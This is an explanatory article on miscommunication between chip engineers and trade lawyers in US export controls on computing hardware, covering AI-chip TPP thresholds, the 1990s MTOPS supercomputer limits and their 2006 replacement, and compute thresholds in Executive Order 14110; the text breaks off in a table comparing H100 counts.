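# Miscommunication between chip engineers and trade lawyers in rules on AI computing hardware

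## What the engineer measures and what the lawyer needs

Export controls on AI computing hardware are legal limits on who may buy, receive or use the chips that train and run large AI models. The United States writes the most detailed controls, which rely mainly on numerical thresholds. A chip above a certain speed needs a government licence before it can be exported to certain countries, while a slower chip usually doesn't. Engineers know what such a threshold means for a given chip, and lawyers have to turn it into a text that an exporter, a customs officer or a judge can apply. The two professions share much of their vocabulary, including "operation", "performance" and "bandwidth", but don't always mean the same thing by it. Regulators have had to rewrite several rules for reasons that look, at least at first, like miscommunication between engineers and lawyers.

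### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. A company that wants to send an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, to a buyer in China begins by classifying the chip. BIS keeps a list of goods in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods, and computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. According to a 2025 summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, paragraph a of 3A090 covers any chip with a "total processing performance" (TPP, the legal measure of speed) of 4,800 or more. It also covers slower chips, down to a TPP of 1,600, if they have enough TPP per square millimetre.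 The company normally calculates these figures itself.

The ECCN then determines the licence requirement, because each entry lists reasons for control and each reason applies to a set of destinations. When 3A090 first appeared, in October 2022, it targeted China. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, told its staff at the time to contact its export office before shipping such items there. BIS later added more countries. In January 2025 its "AI Diffusion" rule extended the requirement for the fastest chips to the whole world, but four months later BIS said it would rescind the rule. The controls generally cover chips made in Taiwan too, because the "foreign direct product" rules extend US jurisdiction to goods that foreign plants make with certain US technology or equipment.

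If the company needs a licence, its application must state each item's total TPP, summed over all its chips, according to CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulations. Officials then apply a review policy, such as a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant will almost certainly lose, or "case-by-case" review, which gives it a real chance. A BIS rule (Federal Register, 2026) moved some exports to China and Macau from the first policy to the second. To qualify, the chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter must meet a long list of conditions. Engineering figures can therefore determine both whether a company needs a licence and how likely it is to get one.

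Some controls depend on what the exporter knows. An ordinary component may need a licence if the seller knows it will go into a supercomputer in China. "Knowledge" has a specific legal meaning. In the definition that Berkeley Lab reproduced for its staff, it includes awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. A seller who deliberately avoids asking where a shipment is going has knowledge in this sense. An engineer new to the term will probably assume a narrower meaning.

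Exporters read the technical notes closely because of the penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties can reach $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For most violations, BIS need not show that the exporter meant to break the rule, so an honest multiplication error can lead to a civil penalty.

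The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make rules in several ways, which differ in how much an engineer can say before the text becomes binding. Most US agencies must publish a proposal, collect comments and answer them first, but Congress has exempted export controls from that duty. BIS does sometimes publish proposals, but for AI chips it has mostly used the interim final rule, which takes effect before comments are received. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) took effect on 16 January 2025, with compliance due from 31 January. BIS can also skip comments entirely, as it did with the January 2026 change in review policy, which took effect on the day of publication. The fastest method is the "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one named company. Nvidia disclosed in August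 2022 that it had received such a letter, weeks before the general chip rule came out.

The October 2022 rule drew 43 responsive comments on 78 topics, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered those on chips and computers in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One commenter recalled that BIS did not seem ready to advise the public on the rule shortly after publishing it. BIS replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, through which industry experts advise it, but that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. It had chosen an interim final rule partly because it expected some unintended effects and wanted a way to fix them. That argument is reasonable, and it means that errors in the first version of a chip rule are unsurprising and prove little about how well the drafters understood chips.

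### Operations, bits and bandwidth

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed at which a machine does it. The units differ as kilometres and kilometres per hour do, but their abbreviations differ only by "/s". The AI Diffusion rule included a limit on the amount of work. As Cleary Gottlieb described it, BIS controlled the trained parameters of unpublished models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. If it sustains 40 percent of that, it does about 3.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day, so 30,000 such chips would take about 98 days to reach the limit. Using more chips would shorten the time without changing the number of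 operations needed to reach it.

The phrase "at 16 bits" matters because a figure for a chip's operations per second is incomplete without the bit length. A chip stores each number as a string of binary digits, or bits, and a longer string allows more precision. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits. Neural networks tolerate much less precision, and engineers train and run them at 16 bits, at 8, and lately at fewer. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so the same piece of silicon can process more of them per second.

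Regulators account for the length of the numbers being processed by setting a lower speed limit for longer ones. The October 2022 definition of a supercomputer, as KPMG (2022) quoted it, is a system with a maximum theoretical capacity of 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop, in this usage, is a thousand trillion operations per second.) Speed multiplied by length is 6,400 for both limits. Berkeley Lab's notice miscopied the 64-bit limit as 1090 petaflops.

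Datasheets can also list speeds that apply only to certain networks. Many of the numbers inside a trained network are close to zero, and engineers can set some of them to exactly zero without much loss. If two of every four values in a block are zero, Nvidia's recent chips can skip them, which doubles the nominal speed. Engineers call such a network "sparse" and an ordinary one "dense". Nvidia's headline 16-bit figure for the H100, about 1,979 trillion operations per second, is for sparse networks, as Nvidia discloses in a footnote. The dense figure, which applies to most training runs, is half that.

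The figure is a peak, which engineers calculate from the chip's specifications rather than measure by timing a program. The fastest version of the H100 has 528 matrix units. Each can complete 512 multiply-and-add steps on 16-bit numbers per clock tick, and the clock ticks about 1.83 billion times a second. Multiplying these together and counting each step as two operations gives 989 trillion operations per second. The calculation assumes that every unit has new numbers to work on at every tick, which does not happen for long in practice. Even with careful work by specialists, Meta reported using only 38 to 43 percent of peak when it trained its model Llama 3.1 405B.

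Much of the shortfall comes from moving data. The H100 exchanges data with its memory at about 3,350 gigabytes per second, a rate called memory bandwidth. At its peak speed, the chip must therefore do roughly 295 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Training reaches roughly this ratio because it uses each fetched value many times. When a chatbot answers a single user, the chip reads essentially the whole model from memory to produce each word or piece of a word. It uses each 16-bit parameter for one multiplication and one addition, which is only one operation per byte. The chip then runs at about 3.35 trillion operations per second, a third of one percent of its peak, and a chip with twice the peak and the same memory would answer no faster. Serving many users together brings the chip closer to its peak because it uses each parameter more times per read.

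Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Large models need thousands of chips that constantly swap partial results, so a slow connection leaves fast chips idle. In October 2022 BIS set a limit on this quantity too. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register defines both bandwidths, and its lawyers had to specify details that engineers leave to context. It defines interconnect bandwidth as the total over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, except for links to other chips in the same package. Nvidia advertises 900 gigabytes per second for the H100's dedicated link. Under the rule, an exporter would have to add another 128 gigabytes per second for the ordinary connection to the host computer.

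The rule counts all traffic to and from DRAM, the standard type of working memory, as memory bandwidth, wherever the DRAM is located, unless the exporter has already counted that traffic as interconnect. Every DRAM connection is therefore covered by one of the two definitions. But a chip that keeps its data in a different type of memory on the processor itself, as Groq's chips do, can have a DRAM bandwidth of zero and still move data very quickly.

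### Total processing performance, worked through

TPP condenses chip speed into one figure. BIS introduced it in the 2023 rule, with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total (D = A × B + C). Neural networks consist mostly of this step. The 2 is there because chipmakers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. For the H100 at 16 bits, the peak is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Doubling 494.5 gives 989, the dense datasheet figure, and multiplying that by the bit length of 16 gives 15,824. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast and each number is half as long, so the result is nearly the same.

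| Number format | Dense peak, trillion operations per second | Speed × bit length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| 16 bits | 989 | 15,824 |
| 64 bits | 67 | 4,288 |

The small gap between the top two rows comes from rounding. The H100's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. The 64-bit row shows that the trade-off between speed and bit length is only a rule of thumb. Nvidia gave this chip relatively little 64-bit hardware because AI has no use for it. BIS dealt with that by taking the highest value, so an exporter cannot pick the row that suits it.

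Each part of the definition rules out a different answer. Using the sparse figure would give about 31,700 for the H100, and counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation would give 7,900. The H100 adds up its 16-bit products in a 32-bit running total, so a reader could also argue that the bit length is 32, which would double the result. Under the rule, only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication counts. None of these readings would change the H100's status, but for a chip near the limit, a factor of two determines whether it needs a licence.

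In the 2022 version of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used trillions of "operations" per second without defining an operation. A commenter pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a practitioner's guide with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, then decided to change the rule's text instead.

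### Two demands on one number

An engineer wants a number that predicts how a chip will perform on a task. The best way to get one is to run the task or, if that isn't possible, to run something similar and correct for the differences. The result depends on the software, the cooling, the size of the model and the number of users. Engineers don't see this as a flaw, because real performance depends on the same things.

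The same dependence on software makes a measured speed almost unusable for a lawyer. An exporter has to calculate the figure before shipment, when it may not know what the buyer will run. Two exporters with the same chip have to reach the same answer. If the case goes to court, the government has to prove the figure against an opponent with its own experts. A measured speed makes each of these requirements harder to meet. A chip could even be exported legally and exceed the limit a year later because someone wrote a better compiler.

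Theoretical peak avoids most of this, since anyone with the specifications can compute it. BIS also told exporters to assume the highest value that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. An engineer may find it odd to treat sales literature as a measurement, but it appeals to a litigator because a company would struggle to dispute its own brochure. However, a manufacturer that wants to stay below a limit has a reason to claim less. BIS also wrote that the rate must be the maximum theoretically possible, and since January 2026 it has required an independent laboratory to test chips before they go to China or Macau under the milder review policy.

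Elsewhere in the 2023 rule, BIS again chose a test that can be settled on paper. It exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers had not "designed or marketed" them for data centres. Engineers can't measure marketing with an instrument, but a court can read an advertisement, and the drafters needed some way to avoid restricting gaming hardware.

TPP works fairly well as a legal measure, although it predicts a chip's performance on AI workloads rather poorly. As the arithmetic on memory shows, one chip can answer a user several times faster than another with the same TPP. Anyone who treats TPP as a measure of usefulness, including the official who sets the limit, will therefore misjudge chips.

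### When a flaw counts as a miscommunication

A flaw in a chip rule counts as a miscommunication here only if the text conflicts with how the hardware works and the record suggests that the drafters did not intend the result. Without both conditions, any bad chip rule could be blamed on lawyers who don't understand chips, and the charge would mean little.

Many flaws in the rules do not come from misunderstanding the hardware. In early 2025, for example, the licence table for 3A090 applied one control to the entire entry "except 3A090.a", which left out the most powerful processors. The Federal Register (2025) corrected the words in February to "3A090.a". The mistake was a typing error with unusually high stakes. BIS certainly did not intend the original wording, and another paragraph of the regulations already had the requirement right.

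Other flaws aren't misunderstandings, because the drafters accepted them deliberately. For example, a chip's peak speed is much higher than its real speed, and an engineer new to the subject might well call the use of peak speed a blunder. But BIS wrote "theoretical peak" into the definition after working on it with an advisory committee that knew the difference. The drafters accepted a poorer prediction in return for a number that everyone can compute, though one may think this a bad compromise.

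Complaints from industry need more care. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) called the AI Diffusion rule "uninformed by accurate data, market realities, and industry expertise". Its members sell the chips, and it objected largely that the rule covered too many products in too many countries, which may be what the drafters wanted. Taken alone, the statement is evidence of opposition rather than miscommunication. A narrow technical claim is better evidence, even from an interested party, because others can check it. The complaint that the 2022 rule left the word "operations" undefined was such a claim, and the agency conceded the point. This is close to a clear example of miscommunication, because the rule relied on an agreed unit that the industry did not have, and there is no sign that BIS wanted exporters to reach different totals for the same chip.

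Some rules were right when BIS wrote them but became wrong as products changed. A speed limit set above every desktop computer of its day will eventually cover desktop computers. Whether that is a failure of understanding depends on what the drafters could have known. If the faster product was already on a public roadmap, or an engineer could have quickly designed around the limit, it is a weak defence to say that technology changed. That defence is good if the product relied on a later invention. Some cases fall in between, where the failure is a matter of degree.

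Intention is the harder condition to establish because the deliberations are mostly unpublished. BIS shares the background of its controls with its advisory committees, particularly in closed sessions, and companies may file comments with the confidential parts removed. The available evidence is the text of each rule, the public comments, the agency's replies and the later corrections. None of these is neutral. An agency that amends a limit may have found an error, or may have changed its policy and called the change a clarification. The most persuasive evidence is a reply in which BIS accepts a specific technical point and rewrites the text to match. Without such a reply, any claim about what the drafters misunderstood is an inference.

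## The supercomputer limits of the 1990s and their replacement in 2006

US officials were controlling supercomputers, which governments use to design nuclear weapons and break codes, three decades before AI chips had their own entry. In 1991 the Commerce Department began to decide which computers needed an export licence by their "composite theoretical performance" (CTP), a score in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 2000 the government's computer experts considered the score invalid, but BIS kept using it for computers until 2006. Congress's audit agency, now named the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined nearly every change of the limit, so the case is well documented.

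### How the score worked

BIS reprinted the whole method in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), because some chip entries still relied on it after computers no longer did. An exporter started with each "computing element", typically one arithmetic unit, and took its rate from the shortest execution time that the manufacturer certified. The exporter then multiplied the rate by a factor for the length of the numbers, where WL is the length in bits:

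L = 1/3 + WL/96

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. (In TPP, a 16-bit operation counts only a quarter as much as a 64-bit one.)

Finally, the exporter added up the elements' scores at a discount, since processors that work together lose time exchanging data. If the processors shared a memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75 percent, so eight identical processors scored 1 + 7 × 0.75 = 6.25 times as much as one. If they had separate memories, the discount grew with the number of processors. Each one beyond the 256th counted for at most 30 percent, and slow links could reduce that further.

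This formula reflected an understanding of parallel computers, but every input came from the design, so the exporter never had to run a program. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that in May 2000 the government's Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee considered running a test instead. The test was Linpack, a standard program that times a computer as it solves large systems of equations. The committee objected that the result changes with the operating system, which the exporter may not know. Computer companies added that the industry would never agree on a test, and that designers could defeat the purpose of any test once officials had chosen it. The committee also considered counting processors, but found that the industry had no agreed definition of a processor.

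### The limits and the machines

The most important limits applied to "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. From January 1996, civilian buyers in these countries could receive a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000. The President ended the distinction between civilian and military buyers in August 2000. The table compares the civilian limit with the commercial machines of the time, using figures from successive GAO reports, including *Export Controls* (2002). It omits an increase in the limit in July 1999.

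| Date of change | Tier 3 limit, MTOPS | Commercial machines at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | US machines of 4,000 to 5,000 already in wide use, according to a 1995 study |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Clusters of ordinary computers at up to about 70,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Fastest mass-market processor at 3,000 to 4,000; eight-processor machines of 26,000 expected in early 2001 |
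| January 2001 | 85,000 | A 6,100 processor, expected in autumn 2000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | One company making a 32-processor server near this level by May 2002 |

GAO calculated that the limit had risen nearly a thousandfold since 1993.

Officials setting the 1996 limits relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University. The three researchers assessed which computers the government could still keep track of, using criteria that included a machine's size, how many units its maker sold, whether dealers sold it and how easily an owner could upgrade it. A small machine that dealers sell by the thousand is harder to trace than a large one that its maker installs. They argued that a model becomes uncontrollable after about two years on open sale,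 because owners replace their machines and the maker no longer knows where the old ones go. They judged computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS to be uncontrollable already and expected those of 7,000 MTOPS to become so by 1997.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence behind these conclusions. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand, and the study did not estimate the control costs it treated as intolerable. GAO also looked for foreign suppliers and found few. US companies dominated the market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to US controls. GAO therefore concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily obtain computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

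Much of this dispute was about the meaning of "available". Goodman and his colleagues meant that so many American machines were spread across the world that nobody could track them. GAO used the legal test of foreign availability, which is whether a buyer could get a comparable machine from a non-US source. Both findings could be true of the same computer. Of all the flaws in this case, this confusion is the closest to a miscommunication in the strict sense, and it persisted. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) criticised the President's report on the July 1999 change for implying more foreign supply than the evidence supported. In testimony the following year, GAO added that "widely available" and "uncontrollable", the terms on which the government based that change, had no clear definition and appeared in neither law nor regulation.

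The January 2002 limit had a similar weakness. Industry representatives told Defense Department officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the President's report and found that only Unisys made such a server. Other companies cited a lack of software and customers. An engineer can truthfully say that a 32-processor server will soon be possible, but the law required a finding about what other countries could supply. Commerce had the authority to formally study foreign availability but did not. Its officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources.

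### Six months in Congress

After the 1996 change, exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress tightened the rules in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997. Under section 1211, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, a company had to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State, among others, then had ten days to object, and if any did, the company needed a licence. The burden looked small at first. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* used a figure from the Commerce official William Reinsch to estimate two notices a week.

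The President could raise the 2,000 level only after reporting to Congress on the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on US security. Originally, the new level took effect 180 days after the report.

This delay applied to the notification level, not the licence limit. On 30 August 2000 the President raised both to 28,000 MTOPS. The licence limit changed at once, but the notification level stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. When Commerce commented on a draft of GAO's 2000 report, it answered a sentence about the licence limit with a remark about the notification level, and GAO had to explain the difference in print.

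Processors became considerably faster during that wait. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and officials expected a new chip that autumn to score 6,100, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. That is more than the steady rate implies. If speed doubles every 18 months, a common rule of thumb, processors become about 26 percent faster in 180 days. Under the formula, eight of the new processors sharing a memory would score 6.25 × 6,100, or about 38,000. The 28,000 level would therefore be too low for an ordinary eight-processor server by the time it took effect.

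The waiting period also kept the notification levels out of date, because the President changed them so often. He sent reports in July 1999, February 2000 and August 2000. With the 180-day wait, the levels in the first two reports each took effect only two or three weeks before the next report. Exporters were therefore almost always filing notices under a level that the government had already decided was too low. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000, but only for later reports. At the same 18-month rate of doubling, processors gain about 8 percent in 60 days.

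### Machines joined together

A buyer can get around a limit on single computers by ordering a hundred machines that each fall below it, connecting them with commercial network equipment and using free software to divide a problem among them. The advisory committee reported in May 1999 that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, confirmed this in February 2000. Livermore's analysts estimated that clustering added 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers. One of the two clusters that GAO pictured in its 2000 report was in India, a tier 3 country. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective.

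The 70,000 figure needs some caution because GAO itself warned against multiplying one machine's score by the number of machines. That method ignores the time a cluster spends distributing work and exchanging results. Livermore estimated that clusters could reach up to about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel computers. Some problems can't be split among machines at all. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, also said that operating a cluster was harder than building one.

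Government departments drew opposite conclusions about clusters. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 found that a cluster did not match a stand-alone supercomputer, while the State Department argued in 2002 that clusters had made effective control impossible. In 2000 GAO treated clusters as proof that the controls had failed, but in 2002 it objected that a higher limit would give countries computers that they had struggled to build for themselves. Both statements can be right if clusters suit some military problems and not others. Settling the matter would have required examining those problems one by one. Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer had made a start in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), their follow-up for the government. It listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's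 August 2000 report mentioned only 22 of them.

No better formula could have closed the gap, because each computer in a cluster really was slow. The advisory committee's three alternatives to MTOPS would all have left it open. Controlling the network equipment also looked unpromising, because factories around the world made it.

### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a new measure, which BIS adopted in April 2006. Adjusted peak performance (APP) is a weighted sum over the *n* processors in a computer:

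APP = W<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub>R<sub>2</sub> + … + W<sub>n</sub>R<sub>n</sub>

R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second, and the new limit was 0.75 WT.

A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers. Computers built around vector processors, such as Cray's, usually came closer to their peak speed on scientific problems than computers built from ordinary processors. MTOPS made little allowance for this, so a rack of cheap processors could score as high as a vector supercomputer that was far more useful to a weapons designer. The 2006 limit required a licence for vector computers with a peak speed above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and for all other computers above 2.5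 trillion.

BIS called the 0.3 multiplier a rough approximation, based on how the two kinds of computer performed across a range of applications. It was a compromise between what engineers and lawyers wanted, because government specialists ran and compared the workloads once, and exporters then only had to multiply by a constant.

APP also stopped counting operations on short numbers. Under the old formula, four 16-bit operations scored as much as two 64-bit ones, and by the late 1990s cheap processors had special circuits that handled short numbers in batches for video and sound. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), counting these operations overstated a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. The new calculation was also simpler. In 2004, BIS had to issue special guidance on applying the old formula to a newer kind of shared-memory machine. Its *High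 Performance Computer Export Controls* page announced a practitioner's guide to APP that BIS wrote with the advisory committee.

One of the worked figures in the 2006 rule is hard to reproduce. BIS rated a 4 GHz dual-core Itanium at 0.0384 WT, as an example of the chips behind a separate limit of 0.04 WT on computer software and technology. An Itanium core of that period completed four 64-bit operations per clock cycle, so one such chip comes to 0.3 × 2 cores × 4 operations × 4 billion cycles per second, or 0.0096 WT. The published figure is exactly four times that, which would fit a board with four chips. Perhaps the drafters had such a board in mind.

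Several objections still applied after the change. BIS told exporters not to calculate APP for computers connected by a local network, so the measure did not cover ordinary clusters. Yet BIS justified the 0.75 WT limit partly by citing Chinese clusters that already ranked among the 500 fastest computers in the world. APP also reflected the speed of memory and of the links between processors only through its two weights. Since 1999, experts had suggested counting these speeds directly, but BIS said the alternatives were hard to define or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data.

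The legal definition of a vector processor also created a new threshold. It required at least eight vector registers, the chip's short-term stores for rows of numbers, each holding at least 64 numbers. A designer could have cut a chip's score by two thirds by making its registers hold 63 numbers instead. And because APP counted only arithmetic at 64 bits or more, a chip built purely for 16-bit neural networks would score zero, however fast it was. This was not a flaw in 2006, because the government was worried about physics simulations.

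### How much the statute explains

The people who worked with MTOPS knew its limitations early. In December 1997 the Defense Department brought together officials, academics and computer companies to review it. They judged that it still worked for a single processor but could be off by a factor of two for whole systems, and they recommended reviewing any such measure every two years. Congress had given the measure, called "composite theoretical performance," a permanent place in the statute one month before.

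In 2002 Commerce told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require a change of statute. But in February 2006 the President sent Congress a report under the same Act with the new limit in WT, and BIS published its rule 80 days later. Counsel Stack lists no amendments to the section after October 2000. If the Act permitted this change in 2006, it very probably permitted it in 2002, so the four-year delay was due more to Commerce's cautious reading, and to the time the departments took to agree on a better measure, than to the Act's wording.

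The waiting period can't explain much of the lag in the licence limit either, because that limit could change immediately. The 7,000 limit stood for 42 months, from January 1996 to July 1999, and the Act did not exist for the first 22 of them. If processor speed doubles every 18 months, it increases about fivefold in 42 months, compared with 1.26 times in a 180-day wait. Later changes were slow for other reasons too. The Wassenaar states agreed on a higher APP level in December 2009, but the 60-day waiting period did not start until the President's report went to Congress 14 months later, in February 2011, according to a notice reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

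Misunderstanding explains the confusion over "available" and partly explains the premature rise to 190,000 MTOPS. It does not explain the formula's decline, which engineers had predicted, or the clusters, which Goodman and his colleagues had described in 1995, two years before the Act. The statute mainly kept exporters filing notices for machines the government no longer thought worth licensing. Its requirement to study military uses might have done more good, but GAO found the studies inadequate each time, including in its 2006 report on the change to APP, *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*.

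## Operations and operations per second in the 2023 executive order

MTOPS and APP both measured how fast a computer was. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, also set a threshold for the amount of computation that goes into one AI model. The order required companies to report to the Commerce Department but did not control exports. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry.

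### Two limits and the time between them

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set reporting thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations" for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> such operations per second for a computing cluster. Developers of models above the training threshold had to report their training plans, their safety tests and how they protected the models from theft. Owners of clusters at or above the cluster threshold had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The cluster rule applied only to machines in a single data centre, connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. All these figures were to apply until the Department of Commerce set its own.

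A cluster at the limit of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, running at full speed, would take 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 40 percent of its peak, a more realistic rate, it would take 29 days. At that rate, it would reach the biological limit in 42 minutes.

Hamza Chaudhry (2024) did the same division in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He suggested that 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second might be a better cluster limit, because a cluster of roughly that speed could train a model requiring 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months. His figure assumes the cluster runs at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, finishing in three months would take a cluster rated at about 3.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second,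 which is still only a third of the order's limit.

For American developers the mismatch did little harm, since they had to report any large enough model, whatever cluster they trained it on. But a separate provision joined the two limits with an "and". It told Commerce to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained models that might help in cyberattacks. Until Commerce defined such models, a model qualified only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations *and* ran on a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At 40 percent of their dense 16-bit peak, 30,000 H100s perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 98 days, but their combined peak is only 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. A foreign customer who rented them for longer than that could have exceeded the first limit and stayed outside the definition.

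### FLOP, FLOPs and FLOPS

Both limits spell out the unit in full, but confusion arose when people abbreviated it. By an older convention, "FLOPS" means floating-point operations per second, while "FLOPs" is a plural and means a number of operations. The two sound identical, and many writers don't follow the convention. The confusion lasted long enough that a guide to counting computation was titled *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026).

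On the chat server of EleutherAI, an open research group, someone asked why AI had not yet matched the human brain. The questioner wrote that the brain uses about 10<sup>16</sup> "flops", while the language model GPT-3 took 10<sup>23</sup> "flops" to train, ten million times as many. The first figure is almost certainly in operations per second and the second a total number of operations. If both are right, training GPT-3 took as many operations as a brain performs in ten million seconds, or about 116 days.

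Writing about the order also used "FLOPs" and similar abbreviations inconsistently for totals and speeds. A forum post headed *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* gave the cluster limit, a speed, as "10^20 FLOPs". In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used "FLOPs" for the training limit, a total. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis used "FLOPS" and then "FLOP" in the same sentence for the total operations that went into GPT-4, then correctly gave the cluster's speed per second. Even Chaudhry, whose conversion was right, wrote "FLOP" for a model's training and "FLOPs" for the capacity of a data centre.

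The EU's AI Act also has a training limit, 10<sup>25</sup>, and its unit is also written out as "floating point operations". More than a dozen websites that link to Clark's article quote the sentence with "[FLOPs]" added, probably because they copied one another. Most also lost the raised exponent, so the limit became 1025. In a few, the unit is "sliding comma operations", apparently because of translation software.

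Researchers sometimes measure training in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work of a machine that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day, which comes to about 10<sup>20</sup> operations, according to a footnote in *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in a computing journal. The order's cluster limit is also 10<sup>20</sup>, but in operations per second, so a reader who had seen 10<sup>20</sup> used for an amount of training could easily mistake the limit for the same thing.

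Lennart Heim, who worked on widely cited estimates of training computation, reported that readers often mistook his totals for a measure of performance. He thought many readers did not understand what he was measuring, so the abbreviations were not the only problem, and that writers should explain the measure and use words such as "quantity" and "performance". He made these remarks in an online discussion of a proposal to drop "FLOPs" and write FLOP for the quantity and FLOP/s for the speed. Heim had been using FLOPs and FLOPS, as computer engineers did in his experience, but later recommended FLOP and FLOP/s.

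Others in the discussion were less keen. One participant guessed that the spelling made such confusion, which was rare to begin with, only 25 to 50 percent more common, and doubted that anyone would accept FLOP as a plural. Another replied that units work this way, since five metres is written 5 m. The first participant leaned towards plain "operations", which also covers whole-number arithmetic. The order's drafters more or less did this, and it is probably the safest choice in a legal text because it stays clear when read aloud.

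The drafters were careless with a different phrase, "computing power". They called the training total a "quantity of computing power" a few lines after using "total computing power" for the speed available from a cluster. The units beside the numbers make clear which is meant, so the confusion of totals with speeds was the readers' error. Lawyers read the units correctly. When BIS later proposed a rule with the same cluster figure, Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* converted it to 100 exaflops, an exaflop being 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second.

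### The missing bit length

Far fewer people noticed that the order gave no bit length. It defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. A chip's speed depends on the bit length of those numbers, so a cluster has several peak speeds, and the order did not specify which one counted.

Nvidia's datasheet for the fastest H100 lists sparse speeds of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, twice the dense ones. The number of H100s that make up 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second varies accordingly:

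| How the exporter or owner counts | Peak per chip, trillion operations per second | H100s needed for 10<sup>20</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, dense | 989 | about 101,000 |
| 16 bits, sparse | 1,979 | about 50,500 |
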